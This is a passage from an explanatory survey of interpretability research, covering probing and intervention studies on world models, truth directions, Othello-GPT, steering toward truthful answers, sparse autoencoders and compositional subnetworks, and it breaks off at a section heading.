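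Li and colleagues used two models, BART and T5, which each have an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. The Alchemy dataset describes the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The TextWorld dataset consists of text adventure games. They fine-tuned the models to continue these texts, then froze them and trained a linear probe to read the final state of each object.

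In Alchemy, the probe reads the encoder's vectors for the words that first describe a beaker, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". These words state the beaker's original contents, but their vectors can also reflect later instructions because the encoder processes the whole text at once. The table gives the share of objects, and of whole situations, that the probe got completely right.

| What the prediction uses | Alchemy, objects | Alchemy, situations | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, situations |
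|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| The assumption that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The probe beats both baselines, but on single Alchemy beakers it scores only about 11 points higher than it does with random weights. Most of the ability came from the models' original training on general text rather than from the fine-tuning.

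Li and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the encoder's vectors. They wrote two texts with the same starting contents, one ending with beaker 1 drained and the other with beaker 2 drained. They ran both through the encoder and copied the vectors describing beaker 2 from the second run into the first. If those vectors hold the beaker's current state, the decoder should now treat both beakers as empty, although neither text describes both as empty. After the change, 75.4% of T5's next instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART, the share was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

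The decoder therefore uses these representations, at least in a world with a few beakers. The experiment does not show whether a model's mistakes come from a wrong internal state or from failing to use a correct one.

### An agent that designs its own experiments

Mu and Andreas automated the search for a description, but their method could only use existing labels and images. In 2024, Andreas's group and Antonio Torralba's computer vision group built MAIA, an agent that can make new images to test its guesses. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA as a model that handles both text and images and has tools for experimenting on other networks. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Tamar Rott Shaham contrasts MAIA with methods that label data in a single pass.

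*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts, and its instructions to the agent show how a session works:

1. The agent retrieves the real images that activate the unit most.
2. It forms a hypothesis and writes a short Python program to test it, usually with one to three new images. It can generate them from a description or edit existing ones.
3. It runs the images through the network and measures the unit's activation.
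4. It revises the hypothesis and tries again. After 25 rounds, it must give a description and a short label.

If the images that activate a neuron most strongly all show dogs on grass, the agent can request images of a dog on a sofa and a lawn without a dog. Network Dissection and compositional explanations cannot make this comparison unless someone has already collected such images. The agent can still miss an alternative explanation that it does not test.

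*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a successor to MAIA that looks for visual attributes a model relies on. SAIA uses a revised version of MAIA's interface that lets the agent write several blocks of code for one experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones. MAIA originally had to put all its code into one function.

### Why Tegmark's group starts from structure

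The Stanford group starts with an algorithm for a task, so it can find only variables that somebody has already proposed. Searching for structure first can reveal others. It can also help researchers who trace circuits, because a circuit built from the wrong features may be impossible to interpret. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that researchers need a model's true variables before they can turn its circuits into programs that a computer can verify.

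There is also reason to expect models to learn structure that serves many tasks. A model that has read "Paris" has no information yet about the question that will follow, so training favours a representation that helps with questions about geography, history or anything else.

Finding a structure with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Tegmark and his co-authors have responded to this objection with interventions, some of which provide much stronger evidence than others.

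### A map of the world in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map from a language model. They built six datasets of 20,000 to 40,000 names each, covering places in the world, the United States and New York City, as well as historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. They ran each name through the Llama 2 models and trained linear probes on the activation at its last token to predict latitude and longitude for places and a date for everything else.

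The table gives results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and an R² of 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The error columns show the share of other names that the probe places closer to a name's correct answer than it places the name itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, the researchers left a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on it.

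| Dataset | R² | Error | Error on a block left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

More flexible, nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, so the information is available in linear form. But the model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe could supply the geography by learning that places in France are at about 46 degrees north and places in Japan at about 36. Such a probe would put Paris and Marseille at the same latitude and still score well across the world.

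The blocks left out of training test this possibility. The probe's error on unseen countries more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The probe usually put such a country in the right direction relative to the others, though not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, and concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce the same result. Leaving out blocks hurt predictions of dates much less than predictions of places.

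To find out whether the model uses this information, the researchers looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model tracks the release dates of works of entertainment, with a correlation of 0.77. The researchers gave the model prompts saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19" and held the neuron at different values, which changed the predicted decade in all three examples. When they set a different time neuron to zero, the model's errors increased most in sentences about singles released in the early 1990s, often where it had to name the album.

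These experiments show that particular neurons affect predictions about dates. They are much weaker evidence that the model uses a map, because each experiment changes only one neuron in the structure.

### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks, then at Northeastern, and Tegmark asked whether a model represents the truth of a statement as a direction. They used simple statements that Llama 2 was very likely to understand, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

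The researchers began with activation patching. The model read two labelled examples and then judged the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The researchers replaced its activations one at a time with those from a run about Toronto, for which the statement is true. The activations that changed the answer fell into three groups. One was at the city's name, and another was at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. The third was at the end of the statement, including its full stop, so the researchers looked for a representation of truth there.

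In the larger models, true and false statements separated clearly when plotted along the two directions of greatest variation. In Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so a probe trained on one kind would get the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions agreed. Negation had a similar effect in some layers, where statements about cities and their negated versions separated along perpendicular directions.

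The researchers therefore trained some probes on statements together with their opposites, and these probes generalised better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary. The probability of the text could not explain these results. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some negated statements.

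Marks and Tegmark compared two ways of finding the direction. Logistic regression finds a boundary that separates true from false statements, and can tilt the direction to avoid interference from another feature. The alternative is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They then added each direction to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted it for true ones. The effect of adding it is

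$$\frac{D_{\text{shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

where $D$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If $D$ is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises it from −0.6 to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model now accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones.

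| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
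| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities changes the model's judgement of Spanish vocabulary, so the model uses something that the two subjects share. That something may not be truth, because the direction in the last row came from nonfactual text and was poor at classifying true statements, but still had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark point out that likely and true statements coincide almost perfectly in the Spanish data, though they could not fully explain the result. Their statements are also too simple to separate "true" from "commonly believed".

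Orgad and colleagues at the Technion later found that their error probes transferred only between similar tasks. They studied free-form answers, which are much messier than Marks and Tegmark's statements, so the two results do not directly conflict.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a possible origin for truth directions in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In their toy setting, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones, so telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next. Their one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line.

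### Weekdays on a circle

Truth is a single direction in these studies, but some concepts may need more than one. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle form an irreducible feature because each limits the values of the other, whereas latitude and longitude could be two separate features.

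They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder has to use few directions at a time, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar directions. They grouped similar directions from GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scored how irreducible each cluster was. The clusters for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The points in each of these clusters lay around a circle in calendar order.

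A circle suits calendar arithmetic. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day $\alpha$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

With the days evenly spaced around a circle and Monday at 0 degrees, neighbouring days are a seventh of a turn apart, about 51.4 degrees. Friday is day 4, at 205.7 degrees, or (−0.90, −0.43). Adding three days rotates this point by another 154.3 degrees to 360 degrees, which is the same as 0, so the answer is Monday. On a straight line, Friday plus three would be day 7, which does not exist, and the model would need an extra rule to return to the start.

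Engels and colleagues tested the models on questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has a circular representation of the days, but it got only 8 right, and random guessing would get about 7. A model can evidently have a suitable structure without being able to use it for the task.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the day to another point on the circle and set the rest of that token's activation to its average over all the prompts. If the prompt asks for the day two days after Monday, moving Monday to Thursday should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday. In early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation. It is a stronger test than those for maps and truth, because the averaging removes other information about the day from that activation. The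 researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

The plane that the autoencoder had found without any arithmetic questions also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it was slightly less effective than a plane fitted to the task. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked, but the fitted plane had almost no effect. This supports the hope that structure found without reference to a task can be useful for that task.

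The intervention shows that the models read the day from the circle, but it does not show that they add by rotating it. According to *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), a 2026 paper by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reports that Llama solves such problems with ordinary base-10 addition.

Gupta and colleagues also question whether the space between the days on the circle means anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same movement in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

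They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation of Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. When they moved the representation around the circle in an early layer, the model's output stayed nearly constant near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Weekdays are themselves separate, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

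### Learning in small pieces

Tegmark's group has also looked for structure in how models improve. As language models get larger, their average prediction error falls smoothly along a power law, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. In their model, knowledge comes in pieces called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. They assume that networks learn the most useful pieces first, and that text requires the $k$th piece with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

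After a network has learned $n$ pieces, the avoidable error comes from the rest:

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law. With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the number of pieces multiplies the avoidable error by $2^{-0.4}$, or 0.76. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks with these frequencies. Networks learned each task abruptly, but their average error across all the tasks fell smoothly.

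If language works the same way, researchers could in principle explain a large model piece by piece. In the Pythia family of language models, however, the error dropped at one particular model size for some tokens but at several sizes for most. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens takes many quanta. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel rather than one after another.

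## Harvard's Kempner Institute draws on neuroscience and visualisation

While Tegmark's group brought habits from physics to interpretability, researchers at Harvard University borrowed more from neuroscience. Harvard's Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence starts from the premise that studying brains can help explain machines, and vice versa. The university expected discoveries to flow in both directions when it announced the institute in *New University-wide institute to integrate natural, artificial intelligence* (2021). The institute's *Kempner Timeline* (2026) dates the official launch to September 2022 and the first research fellows to 2023.

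The Harvard work on neural networks has counterparts to several ideas from neuroscience. Neuroscientists record the activity of cells, perturb some of them to see what changes, and compare the patterns that different stimuli produce. They also study how a brain develops. Research on vision produced the theory of sparse coding, in which only a few of many available cells are active for any one scene.

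Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who came to interpretability from data visualisation, co-wrote the Harvard papers on Othello and on truthful answers, but neither paper lists a Kempner affiliation. The institute's name appears on later papers about training and about sparse autoencoders.

### A language model that plays Othello

A model that predicts sequences well might have memorised a long list of correlations, or it might represent the process that produces the sequences. Andreas's group had found some evidence of such representations using stories about beakers. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for them using the board game Othello, which has simple rules but far too many possible games to memorise. The team included David Bau, by then at Northeastern.

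Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Someone with only a list of moves therefore has to work out what the board looks like.

The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the model got no information about the rules or the shape of the board. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, with a fifth held back for testing, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version, 0.01% for the random-game version and 93.29% for an untrained model. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening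 moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of the game tree. A model trained on the rest still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate across all layers. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Probe | Random weights | Championship games | Random legal games |
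|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, two layers | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on a network with random weights, so its extra flexibility alone can't explain the 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

To check that the model uses this representation, they edited it. They chose one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white, and adjusted the activations $x$ at the latest move until the probe reported the altered board $B'$:

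$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the board the probe predicts, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that board is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Unlike probe training, this procedure changes the activations rather than the probe. Later layers can still use unedited information from earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

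If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, the model's $N$ most likely moves should be exactly those. Each wrong move counts as two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out. Over 1,000 test positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit, or about one wrong move in 17 positions, and 2.68 without it. A better test used another 1,000 boards that legal play can't produce, which the model therefore can't have seen in training. On those, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

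The researchers also used these edits to show which squares influenced a prediction. They changed each square in turn, measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell, and coloured the board accordingly. For the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy. These maps highlight squares on the board, which was never part of the model's input, whereas an ordinary saliency map would highlight earlier moves in the list.

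### Mine and yours

Less than a year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the conclusion that the model represented the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they trained linear probes on the same model but relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Their best probe was 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe for black and white and 98.7% for a nonlinear one. Nanda was working independently at the time and Lee was at the University of Michigan.

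Suppose the model writes +1 along some direction if the disc on a square belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The value for a disc that stays black then switches between +1 and −1 as the turns alternate, so no fixed direction means "black". A nonlinear probe can still recover the colour by combining the sign with whose turn it is, though the model itself may never need to. Some attention heads also attended only to every other move, which is consistent with the model tracking whether discs belong to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether they are black or white.

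With the right labels, an edit required only adding a vector to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method on the same test. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors.

However, the model's internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. It may use a shortcut when few squares are left. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors, so the model seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

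In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested the finding by training seven language models of different designs on the game. They report that all seven learned the board's layout, with similar features. But a program can calculate Othello's exact board state at every move, and most text has nothing comparable to check a probe against.

### Steering a model towards true answers

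Kenneth Li, the first author of the Othello paper, and other Harvard researchers next tried to put an internal representation to practical use. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The team ran right and wrong answers through Meta's LLaMA-7B and trained a linear probe on every attention head to tell them apart. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, while many others did no better than chance.

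They therefore left most heads alone. For each of the 48 most accurate, they took the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. While the model writes, their method shifts the head's activation $h$ at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of activations along it and $\alpha$ is the strength, usually 15. The shift is the same for every token, so it adds almost no computation, and the researchers could even build it permanently into the weights.

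A model can avoid saying anything false by answering every question with "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Two fine-tuned language models graded the answers, and a human check showed that they rated slightly too many as true.

| Model and method | True | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% |
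| LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, both | 53.5% | 51.4% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca, intervention | 66.6% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna, intervention | 88.6% | 74.0% |

Alpaca's score doubled, but for LLaMA, putting a few examples in the prompt worked better than the intervention. Vicuna's score also rose, but its share of informative answers (the second column divided by the first) fell from about 93% to 84%.

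The size of the improvement depended on the direction used. In a separate comparison on LLaMA, the difference of averages raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a probe's own direction raised it to 34.8% and a random direction to 31.2%. Marks and Tegmark also found that a difference of averages was often the more effective way to change a model's judgement. Without any adjustment, the intervention improved multiple-choice accuracy on three other tests by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

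What the researchers were steering is less clear. A shift of fifteen standard deviations is far outside the range that ordinary inputs produce, so the experiment is open to the Stanford group's objection that steering can control a model without revealing how it normally reasons. Li and colleagues do not claim to understand what the shift does inside the model, and they limit "truth" here to avoiding common misconceptions.

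### Why Saphra studies how mechanisms form

Naomi Saphra, a Kempner fellow who was due to join Boston University in 2026, takes her standard of explanation from evolutionary biology. In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, she recalls that Europeans once thought a bird was honoured to raise a cuckoo's chick. People could recognise that the host was being tricked only by considering how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nobody can understand why a model works without knowing its origins.

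The argument matters for experiments on finished models. A structure inside a network may be a side effect of training that does nothing, like the human chin on some accounts, or a relic, like the tailbone. If other parts of the network have adapted to a relic, removing it will do damage even though it serves no real function, and an experimenter will wrongly conclude that the model relies on it.

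Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this on BERT's grammar in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). Saphra is the last author and lists Kempner as her affiliation, though she was at New York University for most of the project. Earlier researchers had found that some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When BERT predicts "nests" in the phrase "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds".

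Chen and colleagues tracked this internal pattern through training. It appeared abruptly in all three of their runs, during a steep fall in the model's prediction error. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at BLiMP, a test in which it has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one. The order suggests, but does not prove, that the pattern made this ability possible. Across training runs, models that showed more of the pattern were not consistently more capable.

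The researchers therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

where $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual error in predicting hidden words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention that any head pays between the two. A positive $\lambda$ penalises grammatical attention and a negative one rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

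| Grammatical attention | Prediction error | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure during training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. This is better evidence than removing heads from a finished model, because the network had all of training to learn an alternative. Guessing scores 0.5 on BLiMP, and the penalised model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over that score, so the structure is necessary for only some of BERT's grammar.

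Briefly suppressing grammatical attention improved the model slightly, though the benefit was no longer significant with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the grammatical strategy is so simple that the model learns it early, at the expense of another useful strategy. Studying only the finished model could not have revealed this competition. If the penalty lasted too long, the usual jump in grammatical attention never came, even after they lifted it.

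### From sparse coding to the sparse autoencoder

Sparse coding came to interpretability from the study of vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a sparse code trained on natural images learns small, oriented, edge-like patterns similar to those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Interpretability researchers apply the same mathematics to a network's activations.

The aim is to write each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a dictionary $D$, with non-negative amounts $z_i$:

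$$x \approx Dz = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Minimising the squared error $\|x - Dz\|^2$ is not enough, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions offers many perfect answers. Take $x = (3, 3)$ and the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. Three units each of the first two reproduce $x$, and so do 4.24 units of the third alone. A penalty on the total amount makes the first answer cost 6 and the second 4.24, so it favours the answer with a single direction. One loophole remains. Doubling the length of every direction and halving every amount would leave the sum unchanged but halve the penalty, so the directions may have a length of at most one. The result is

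$$\min_{D,\; z \ge 0}\ \sum_x \|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of using more of the dictionary.

Sparse coding solves a new minimisation problem for every $x$, which is slow for hundreds of millions of activations. An SAE instead learns one formula that estimates the amounts in a single step:

$$z = g(W^{\top}x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d$$

Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and the two constant terms to minimise the same kind of objective, with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of $Dz$. The function $g$ keeps most amounts at zero, and SAE designs differ mainly in which $g$ they use.

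### What each SAE design assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard's engineering school, a Harvard physics programme and the Kempner Institute, argues that this choice limits which concepts an SAE can find. The paper borrows the idea of a receptive field from neuroscience, where it means the set of stimuli that make a cell respond. In an SAE, the receptive field is the region of activation space where one entry of $z$ is above zero. An entry can stand for a single concept only if its region matches the region the concept occupies.

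| Design | How it sets the amounts | Shape of a receptive field | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Zero for anything below a threshold | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | Zero for all but the $k$ largest | A group of pyramids around certain directions | Those that differ in angle and need equally many directions |
| SpaDE | Based on distance from learned reference points | A neighbourhood | Those that are far apart |

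Suppose three concepts lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along the same line from the origin. No ReLU entry can isolate the middle one, because any flat boundary that puts it on the active side also puts at least one of the others there. The angle can't distinguish them either, since all three lie in the same direction.

Hindupur and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with artificial clusters in two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU each had an entry with a perfect F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, for a cluster that a straight line could separate, but no entry scored above 0.5 for a cluster that no line could separate. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK could explain 80% of a cluster's variation only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no single small $k$ suited all five.

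They designed SpaDE to avoid both problems, and it scored 1.0 on each of the first two clusters. It also produced the most specific entries on DINOv2, an image model, with perfect scores for some of the ten classes, such as French horns and petrol pumps. However, the artificial tests contained the difficulties that SpaDE was built for. The researchers also studied only concepts that exclude one another, whereas a single word can be plural, French and about food at once. They offer SpaDE as an example of fitting the tool to the data and do not claim it is the best SAE. Other researchers have developed the geometry further. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts methods that treat concepts as directions with those that treat them as points.

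### SAEs that learn the same dictionary twice

SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different dictionaries of directions. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained SAEs on image models four times, changing only the random seed. Several of the researchers were at the Kempner Institute, and Wattenberg did his part of the work at Harvard. The team matched the directions in two dictionaries as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.54 for a TopK SAE on DINOv2.

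As a first approximation, they take this to mean that half the concepts reappeared and half were new. The average could also mean that every direction moved by about 57 degrees. Either way, a researcher who names a concept from one run may not find it in the next.

Their remedy comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method of 1994 that describes data through its extreme examples. An ordinary SAE may place its directions anywhere. An archetypal SAE has to build each one as a weighted average of real activations:

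$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

A clustering algorithm picks out 32,000 typical activations, which form the rows of $C$. The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to one, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction that allows directions to differ slightly from the data. With this correction, stability on DINOv2 rose to 0.93, and the SAE explained 89.3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89.5% for TopK.

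A dictionary can be stable across runs without being accurate. Convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method, was just as stable but explained only 55.5% of the variation. Fel and colleagues' pseudocode also starts $W$ at the same values in every run, which may account for some of the agreement. They therefore also tested the dictionaries' content, by making collages of four objects each and checking whether some entry signalled each object's presence. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE's accuracy was 94%, compared with 81% for TopK. With 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the difference is larger than it looks. In ordinary photographs, the concepts the archetypal SAE found included dogs' shadows and barbers as distinct from their customers.

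### How far the comparison with brains goes

A neuroscientist can usually record only a small fraction of a brain's cells, and stimulating or silencing some of them tends to affect their neighbours. The brain also changes between trials. Li and colleagues could read every activation in Othello-GPT, change its internal representation of one square and run the same game again. Chen and colleagues could retrain BERT from scratch with one term of the loss function changed, whereas nobody can rerun an animal's development.

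Researchers with complete access to a network's data still have to interpret it. Li and colleagues had every number in the network but missed its linear representation of the board because they looked for the colours a human spectator would see. Having more data also creates more chances to find a pattern by accident, as when a brain scan seemed to detect activity in a dead salmon.

The analogy is weaker still for sparse coding, which in neuroscience is a theory of how the brain itself represents the world. An SAE only describes the activations of a trained model, and the model may not use the features the SAE finds. Harvard hoped that neuroscience and AI would each lead to discoveries in the other, but these studies apply ideas from neuroscience to AI. None of them compared a network's activity with recordings from a brain.

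## Brown asks whether models contain the parts that theories of mind propose

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, takes her hypotheses from old arguments in cognitive science, including whether thinking requires symbols (discrete units that a mind combines by rules) and how words get their meaning. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) considered whether language models could serve as models of how people understand language.

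When a theory holds that a mind needs a certain part, Pavlick and her colleagues look for that part in a network that nobody designed to have it. Finding it would show that networks can learn such a part from data, which some theorists have denied, but not that people's minds work the same way. Pavlick is also wary of words like "meaning" and "reasoning" and often puts air quotes around them, according to the interview *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* (2024).

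### Looking for the parts of a rule

A system represents "blue circle" compositionally if it can represent blue and circle independently of each other. Critics of neural networks have long argued that they only match new inputs to stored templates, and that AI therefore needs built-in symbolic machinery. Most earlier experiments tested whether networks could handle new combinations, and the networks usually failed. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, point out that such failures don't prove a network lacks compositional representations. A system with separate representations of shape and colour might still call a blue circle red if it had learned that blue is very rare.

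They therefore looked inside the networks. In one of their tasks, a network receives four images, each showing two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touching it. The network has to pick the image that breaks this rule. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or store a single template for both.

1. Train a network on the whole rule, then freeze its weights.
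2. Learn a mask that switches individual weights off, so that the remaining subnetwork judges "inside" and ignores "touching". A penalty keeps the subnetwork small.
3. Test the subnetwork on puzzles where the odd image fails only on "inside", and on puzzles where it fails only on "touching".
4. Remove the subnetwork from the full network and give what is left the same two tests.

If the network checks the two conditions separately, the subnetwork might score 90% on "inside" and 40% on "touching", while the rest of the network scores 45% and 85%. If the network uses one template, removing the subnetwork should lower both scores equally.

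Lepori and colleagues tested image networks on pairs of conditions drawn from "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. They also tested a small BERT model on grammatical agreement, where the odd one out might be "the picture by the ministers interest people". The differences were generally consistent with separate parts, though few networks divided the task perfectly. In networks trained on number and touching, for example, the researchers could remove "touching" fairly cleanly, but the weights for number seemed more spread out.

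Since the mask is trained, it might assemble a solution that the network doesn't use. The researchers checked for this by repeating the procedure on networks with random weights. Three of their sets of results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those for the random networks. Pretraining on general text made BERT's parts more consistently separable, but the image networks showed no such benefit.

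The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce separable parts for some simple rules. Lepori and colleagues leave open whether a network can recombine those parts freely, which is much of what advocates of symbolic theories want to explain.

### A relation as an addition

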